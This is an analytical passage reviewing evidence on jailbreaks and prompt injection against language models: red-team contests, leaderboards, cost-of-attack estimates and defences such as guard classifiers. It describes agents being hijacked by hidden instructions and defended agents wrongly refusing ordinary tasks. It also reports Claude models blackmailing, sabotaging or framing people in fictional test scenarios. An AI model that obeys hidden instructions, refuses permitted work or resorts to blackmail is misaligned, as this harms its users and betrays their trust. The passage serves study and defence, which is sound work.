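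A later Gray Swan contest focused on hidden instructions and usually also required that the agent's final response give the user no sign of the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report per-attempt success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

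| Contest or platform | People | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt practice area, 2023 | over 2,800 | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Crucible, 2024–2025 | 1,674 | 214,271 | 4,214 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan, agents, 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | about 3.4% |
| Gray Swan, hidden instructions | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The last column can't show whether models became safer between 2023 and 2026, because the tasks, models and contestants all changed. Comparisons within one contest are more useful. In the hidden-instructions contest, the organisers concealed the models' names, and similar numbers of people attacked most of the models. The ranking stayed much the same throughout.

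Later tests support that ranking. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat a well-defended model therefore seem to exploit weaknesses many models share, while those that beat a weak model may only exploit that model's own gaps.

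The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of the number of weaknesses. One contestant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, warns that a larger set of attacks may just repeat the same one, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but this would not remove attacks that differ by a few words.

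In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, to focus on attacks against agents. The relaunch included a $300,000 contest on hidden instructions, running until 2 November. Kahn reports that about 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community and that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If success rates fall in future contests, part of the drop could be due to having fewer good attackers.

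### Ordinary users and real harm

Contest success rates don't show how often ordinary users get past a model's safeguards. Contestants volunteer, compete for money and can fail thousands of times without losing their accounts. In the hidden-instructions contest, they could also read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess both.

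For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single hidden message. This claim is too strong, because the rates average over all attempts, including beginners', and an expert could do better than the average even with less information. To estimate how often attacks succeed in practice, researchers would also need to know how many hostile messages agents encounter, which a contest can't measure.

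Contests also don't measure how much harm a successful attack would enable. HackAPrompt's organisers deliberately chose harmless target phrases that a program could check. Gray Swan's contestants got agents to take more serious actions, such as disclosing another patient's medical records, but the records and tools were simulated. In a real hospital, the damage would depend on what the agent could access and whether anyone had to approve its actions.

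The human jailbreaks of 2024 have a similar limitation, because few of the testers had the technical background to judge whether the instructions they obtained would work.

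## Evidence from released models

Developers usually add other safeguards to a released chat model, which may include running guard classifiers on prompts and responses, looking for patterns of misuse, and suspending accounts. An outside audit tests the model and these safeguards together, so two products can get very different results even if their models had similar safety training.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

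In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard that ranks leading models by how hard their safeguards are to break. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, 23 of which can carry a harmful request on their own. The others add to an attack, for example by encoding the text or sending a follow-up message. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

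The researchers tried the combinations on harmful requests in five areas (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). To save money, they first used eight requests per area and dropped any combination that failed on more than half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for the given model and area.

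| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak found by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The red-teamer's combinations worked far more often than the random ones. Against Grok 4.5, 77% were universal jailbreaks in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But both sets did best in the same areas against the same models, with a correlation of 0.93. The red-teamer therefore seems to have picked more effective techniques, not found weaknesses that the random search had missed.

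Most of the 67 techniques come from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. The researchers rewrote the borrowed prompts because developers tend to patch those that circulate widely. Most of the pool therefore derives from hand-written jailbreaks, although some parts are mechanical, such as text encodings. The leaderboard measures how well a product resists tricks that people have already shared. It doesn't cover adaptive attacks, because the researchers fixed every attack in advance.

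The counts are probably too low. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, the automated judges counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just below the threshold. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the instructions in the successful responses were accurate.

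The security company F5 (2026) published its own comparison in August 2026, and the results support the ranking. F5 also placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on security.

### Estimating the cost of a jailbreak

The averages of $58 and $278 are the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first. They imagine an attacker who tries combinations in random order, screens each on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on about 100:

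cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, and 5% of all combinations are universal. Each combination takes eight attempts, and those that pass take another 95, for an average of 17.5. The attacker needs to try 20 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak, so the expected cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 20 = $17.50.

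By this method, finding the first universal jailbreak costs an estimated $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. Both ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Without the cheap screen, the estimates rise to as much as $954 for Grok 4.5 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers also multiply their measure of the attacker's effort by a factor that grows when the successful combinations resemble each other. This factor is hard to justify for a random search. If 5% of combinations work, the attacker will need about 20 tries whether or not the working ones are alike. The factor would make more sense for an attacker who explores one kind of technique at a time.

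All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested. A jailbreak had to work in only one area to be counted, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The statement's $24 figure for cyberattacks is the average cost per jailbreak found, while the estimated cost of finding the first one in that area is $206.

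### What "none found" means

If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all possible combinations work. The $14,200 figure is based on this limit, since an attacker would then have to try more than 300 combinations on average to find one that works. But the 67 techniques can form over 100 million combinations, so a rate below that limit could still mean anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

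The dollar amount deserves less weight. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for the biology requests on the other two models, although the models' prices differ. It is also the same with and without the cheap screen. But under the researchers' formula, screening should make a hopeless combination much cheaper to reject, because the attacker can drop it after eight attempts instead of 103. The figure therefore looks more like a shared upper limit than a measurement of any one model.

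It also applies only to attackers who search at random. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. While preparing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search that found universal jailbreaks, which it used to improve its safeguards. The search used over 700,000 GPU-hours, according to the model's system card.

In the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading system it tested, though for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A test that finds no jailbreak could therefore have missed one that a specialist would find in a working day.

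FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if none of the known techniques, alone or in combination, reliably gets it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that failing is inexcusable because other developers already use defences that work, but that passing does not make a model secure. The standard is a sensible way to use the leaderboard results, but it sets no limit on false refusals, and the tests cannot detect them because all 360 requests are harmful.

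### Filters and the model's own refusals

Timm and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked them before the model produced anything. The table shows these rates for the two sets of requests, one technical and one openly malicious.

| Area | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100%, 100% | 81%, 100% | 97%, 100% | 81%, 83% |
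| Chemical | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% | 3%, 0% | 39%, 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100%, 100% | 20%, 3% | 0%, 0% | 3%, 8% |
| Explosives | 100%, 100% | 6%, 11% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Cyber | 100%, 100% | 81%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Biology is the only area in which all four services blocked most requests, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. The clearest case is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose service blocked nearly every biology request and almost nothing else. This is good evidence that filters help, although developers may also have put more effort into training their models to refuse biology requests.

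GPT-5.6 Sol's service let through almost all the plain chemistry requests, yet no combination became a universal jailbreak against the model. Its training, or a filter on its responses, must have prevented this, so blocking requests in advance is not the only effective defence.

In cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 Sol probably depended more on its filters. OpenAI reports that the model refused 59% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI attributes the gain to better training of the model itself. The company's tests may use harder attacks than FAR.AI's, so the two sets of results don't conflict. Together, they suggest that a product can resist jailbreaks even if its underlying model often complies with them.

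Among the plain requests, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical ones at least once in ten tries, but none of the 180 openly malicious ones. When Timm and colleagues asked the model to classify the same requests, it rated all but one as harmful. It could evidently recognise the harm when asked, yet it was less likely to refuse when the request contained no obvious sign of bad intent. This resembles the failures on unstated requirements, where models had the relevant fact but often didn't use it.

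### Scale's cyber-misuse prompts

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test in which Scale, a company that red-teams models for developers and other clients, sent 1,849 hand-written prompts to six models in September. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

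The worst result, 44%, came from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. If the worst closed model was close to 16%, its result was more than ten times that of the best two, so here too the choice of product seems to matter a great deal.

The 44% understates what an attacker could get from the open-weight model. Each prompt was a single message, written in advance and not revised after a refusal. Someone who downloads a model can also remove any filters around it, write the beginning of its response, or retrain it. For closed models, the main omission is that the 1,849 prompts don't test them as agents that write and run code. Attackers increasingly use them this way, which is why Oathout and colleagues recommend testing agents.

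Scale's scoring rules for red-teaming account for the user's request and the severity of the harm, which attack success rates do not. Graders first judge the request from the prompt alone, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious in hindsight. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. A working vulnerability scanner is rated medium severity if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. Scale also writes the same topic in four versions of increasing risk and checks that the model becomes more cautious, an approach similar to matched pairs. The violation rates don't include this check, so they can't show whether the two best models also refused legitimate security work.

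### Newer versions and adaptive attacks

Developers often improve resistance to known jailbreaks from one version to the next. 0DIN, a company that keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. It had little time to test Fable 5 and expected that number to rise. The comparison also favours newer models, because developers can train them against known attacks. OpenAI tests its models on jailbreaks from earlier rounds to keep old failures from returning.

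Results are less consistent for new attacks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, including misinformation, fraud and malware. An uncensored model wrote the adaptive attacks and the persuasive rewordings, and a response counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

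| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises hardly ever worked, while attacks that adapted to the model's refusals succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests. These results are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros because Franco's attacker could tailor a prompt to each request, while FAR.AI needed one method that worked on most requests in an area. Many of Franco's requests also fell outside the weapons and cyber areas that the strictest classifiers cover.

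Claude Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the least robust overall. Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which could explain part of the difference. But among requests the models answered, adaptive search succeeded only somewhat more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 (12.1% against 9.7%), while persuasion succeeded over 13 times as often (9.5% against 0.7%). A generally stronger attacker would probably have improved both more evenly, so Fable 5.1 may simply be easier to persuade.

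Claude Fable 5 resisted the adaptive attack better than Claude Opus 4.8, mostly because it declined to reply more often. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the adaptive attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. When the models did reply, the attack worked about equally often, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5.

Grok's resistance to jailbreaks also changed unevenly between versions. In FAR.AI's tests, expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Developers seem to repair the areas they concentrate on, and a newer version may be no safer in the others.

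Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 system card that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in cybersecurity. It says the model's classifiers wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's. The finding about critical-severity jailbreaks is hard to compare with OpenAI's 91.5% or Franco's 8.19% for the persuasive and adaptive attacks combined, because the three results cover different attacks, requests and parts of the product.

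### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. Before the release, participants in an outside bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Shortly after the release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak.

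In a separate report, Amazon researchers described a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The report led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

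Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to its newest models and had unlocked only routine defensive work. Willison (2026) cites the security expert Katie Moussouris, who similarly confirmed that the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code.

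This comparison is strong evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report added little danger, since anyone could have obtained them elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the technique itself adds little danger, because it doesn't test whether the same prompting would have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5 could do things that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to reach a reassuring conclusion.

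The request was difficult to judge because finding a flaw is the first step both in repairing software and in attacking it. The difference is what the user intends to do with the answer, which an ordinary request to fix code doesn't state. Anthropic therefore deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In its view, the Amazon technique got past the block on requests within this margin but didn't produce the harmful behaviour the margin is meant to prevent.

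To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could produce the same results, so the change probably did little to keep this information from an attacker. It mainly restored a boundary that the company had promised to maintain.

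The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

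### A scale for severity

Part of the disagreement was about what the word "jailbreak" covers. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale. The early version that Anthropic published after the relaunch rates cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines four scores:

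- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of these scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

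Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating for capability gain. The same output today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The technique that took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks would also score zero or close to it, judging by Anthropic's own tests.

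The scale is a clear improvement on treating every bypass as equally alarming, and it accounts for actual harm, which attack success rates leave out. Its weakness is that the capability gain depends on what other products allow. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak, attackers already have access to the capability, so a new jailbreak of the better-defended model scores lower. This fairly describes the added risk from one jailbreak, but if every developer set its priorities this way, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to hurry.

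## Attempts to remove or contain the shortcuts

A developer who discovers a shortcut can retrain the model to follow a better rule, add instructions that compete with the shortcut, or leave the model alone and block the harmful result. If retraining replaces the shortcut, the model should resist attacks that look unlike the training examples and still help with harmless requests that resemble those examples. If retraining only adds another shortcut, the model should do badly on both kinds of prompt.

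### Training on known attacks

In adversarial training, developers collect attacks that worked, pair each with the response the model should have given, and train the model on the pairs. This can fix a specific weakness. For example, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests stopped that attack on new requests. Training models to refuse partway through a response works the same way.

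Known attacks often share phrases and formats that ordinary requests in the training data rarely contain, so a model can learn to refuse whatever looks like an attack. As with other shortcuts, a test built from the same data won't reveal the mistake.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) looked for this problem in agents trained to resist prompt injection. They tested StruQ (which separates instructions from outside material), SecAlign (which uses preference training), and Meta's version of SecAlign. Each agent attempted 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, with up to ten steps per task, and could try again if it refused or produced an unusable action. The tasks contained no real attacks, but the researchers added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results.

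| Model and defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, none | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

SecAlign reduced task completion the most, and Mistral finished only one of the 97 tasks with it. Li and Zhao report in their summary that defended models ran out of steps on 99% of tasks and undefended ones on 13%, but the two figures come from different models. Mistral already ran out of steps on 49.5% of tasks without a defence.

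Li and Zhao argue that early failures repeat until the agent runs out of steps. This fits the results for SecAlign on Mistral but not for StruQ on Llama 3. The StruQ model got the first action wrong on 77% of tasks and still completed 80% of them, in about as many steps as the undefended model.

The agent takes its first action before it has seen any outside material, so attack-like phrases in that material can't explain these early failures. SecAlign may have taught the models to treat tools themselves as a cue for refusal. For example, when asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the SecAlign version of Llama 3 responded that it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed a tool for that. StruQ's early failures were mostly malformed actions, and the extra training may simply have damaged the model's ability to produce the required format.

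A separate test with 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts gives more direct evidence of a wording shortcut. The harmless texts used security terms legitimately, as in advice on overriding a timeout setting. Llama 3 refused none of these texts without a defence, but refused 70.5% with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign. Its refusal rate for attacks fell from 82.7% without a defence to 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. This pattern is expected of models that have learned what attacks usually look like.

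These rates probably overstate the problem. Li and Zhao define their sample types partly by outcome, such as harmless texts that the original model answers and the defended model refuses. If they also used those outcomes to choose the samples, the defences were certain to score badly. The test also counts only refusals as resistance, although an agent can resist a hidden instruction by ignoring it and continuing the user's task.

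Meta SecAlign hardly affected ordinary tasks, so Li and Zhao's broader conclusion that defence training breaks agents is too strong. Its reported false refusal rate was 0.2%, which must come from a different set of texts, since one refusal out of 61 would be 1.6%. But Meta SecAlign may still depend on wording. It missed 2.8% of attacks that tried to remove the model's restrictions but 53.4% of direct requests, which lack the usual signs of an attack. It also failed against almost all the adaptive attacks in the test of 12 published defences.

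### Instructions and worked examples

Developers can also add standing instructions to the prompt, which leaves the shortcut in place but may outweigh it. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a role prompt, which describes the model as a safe assistant, with a task prompt, which describes safe answers as its job. It then adds three worked examples to each, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals.

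The table shows how often five small open models responded safely to harmful requests presented through six well-known jailbreaks.

| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role, ordinary examples | Role, refusal examples | Task prompt | Task, ordinary examples | Task, refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
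| Llama-2-7B | 86.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 52.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Without examples, the role prompt and the task prompt each made every model safer. Adding examples to the role prompt raised safety by up to 4.5 percentage points, but adding them to the task prompt lowered it by up to 21.2 points. Qwen-7B was less safe with the task prompt and ordinary examples than with no defence.

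Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts, but their results support the second claim better than the first. Their average gain of about 2 points for role prompts excludes the model with reasoning on, while their average losses for task prompts include it. Across all five models, examples changed the results for role prompts by +0.1 points (ordinary) and −0.9 points (refusals), compared with −6.6 and −8.7 for task prompts. On average across the study's four test sets, examples slightly lowered safety even with role prompts.

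The researchers suggest that examples reinforce the model's role but draw its attention away from a task. If so, longer examples should do more damage to task prompts, but for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, the shorter, ordinary examples did more damage than the refusals. The researchers also tested only one wording of each kind of prompt, and both wordings told the model to refuse harmful requests, so the difference might come from those particular sentences.

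As with the prefixes people tried on the car wash question, a higher score on one kind of request may only mean that the model has become more cautious. The study doesn't settle this, because its XSTest refusal rates are for questions wrapped in jailbreaks and combine the harmless questions with the harmful ones. Llama-2-7B refused 83.4% of them. Since 200 of XSTest's 450 questions are harmful, it must have refused at least 70% of the harmless ones. However, refusing a harmless question is a more understandable mistake when the question arrives inside a jailbreak than when it is asked on its own.

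### Constitutional Classifiers

Guard classifiers don't change the chat model's rules, so they can work even if its shortcuts remain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which screens both prompts and responses. Its training data come from a written list of rules, or constitution, that defines harmful and harmless categories. For example, the constitution allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

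Anthropic turned these rules into training data by using a model without the usual harmlessness training to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless responses. Other programs then translated and paraphrased this material and rewrote it in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generated further attacks. The researchers added harmless material from outside contractors to limit false refusals.

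This process addresses a main cause of shortcuts. Harmful and harmless training examples share a subject, and the same meaning appears in many wordings, so a classifier that judged by vocabulary or format alone would get many examples wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained with more rewriting methods generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

One classifier reads the prompt before the chat model answers. The other reads the response as the model writes it and estimates after each token whether the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless conversations.

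### The human test

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 of them actively tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they usually describe it as over 3,000 hours.

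None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak. A question counted as answered if the response had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none contained answers to all ten. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. One person got answers to six by combining several reports.

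The best attacks mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it seemed harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. One report that initially looked like a universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had detected a problem.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so its result is impressive only if a much less restrictive version can match it.

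Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that answers only some of the questions still exposes a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues would reply that building a weapon takes many steps. If someone needs ten answers and has an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. But the chances aren't independent, and an attacker can keep trying or find a missing step elsewhere. A partial jailbreak is therefore less serious than a universal one, but it can still matter a great deal to someone who lacks only one step.

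### Lower costs and a public challenge

The researchers then trained smaller classifiers on rules about chemical weapons only. In an automated test, these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

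These figures come from a different system than the one people had attacked for over 3,000 hours. The narrower rules also made false refusals easier to avoid. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original set of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, far below 44% but well above 0.38%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be close to one.

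The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants when a response was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real service it could have updated them or investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. Still, the successful attacks show that finding no universal jailbreak in the earlier test did not rule one out.

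### The successor system

In later testing, Anthropic found attacks that made the prompt or the response look harmless when a classifier read it on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. Such disguises also tend to make answers worse. On difficult science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

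The exchange classifier was about 50% more expensive than the earlier pair, so the researchers added a cheap first check. In the final system, this check is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the chat model's internal state. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the larger classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The combination also uses information about harm that the chat model may contain but not act on, as in the experiments on refusal at any depth.

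Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
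| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs much less compute, but its gain in security is less certain because the evidence is a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also emphasise that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%, but the rate for their own version of the older design was only 0.073%.

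Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Participants in the bounty programme hadn't found one for the two-stage system either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result for the final system is therefore good evidence only that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, especially by hand.

Guard classifiers can also learn wording shortcuts from unbalanced training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the resulting errors by about 79% without retraining.

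### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also train a model on the reasons for good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios rather than jailbreaks. In these scenarios, Claude acts as an agent and can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

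The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. It fell to 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

Training on a much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced about the same result. This dataset had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a separate, broader audit, whereas training on cases like the test had not improved the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail there, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

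Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failures mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Jailbreaks have been explained similarly, as using abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Adding unused tool descriptions to the training chats made the model improve faster on the test, even though the harmful requests stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, so some of its good behaviour evidently depended on being called Claude.

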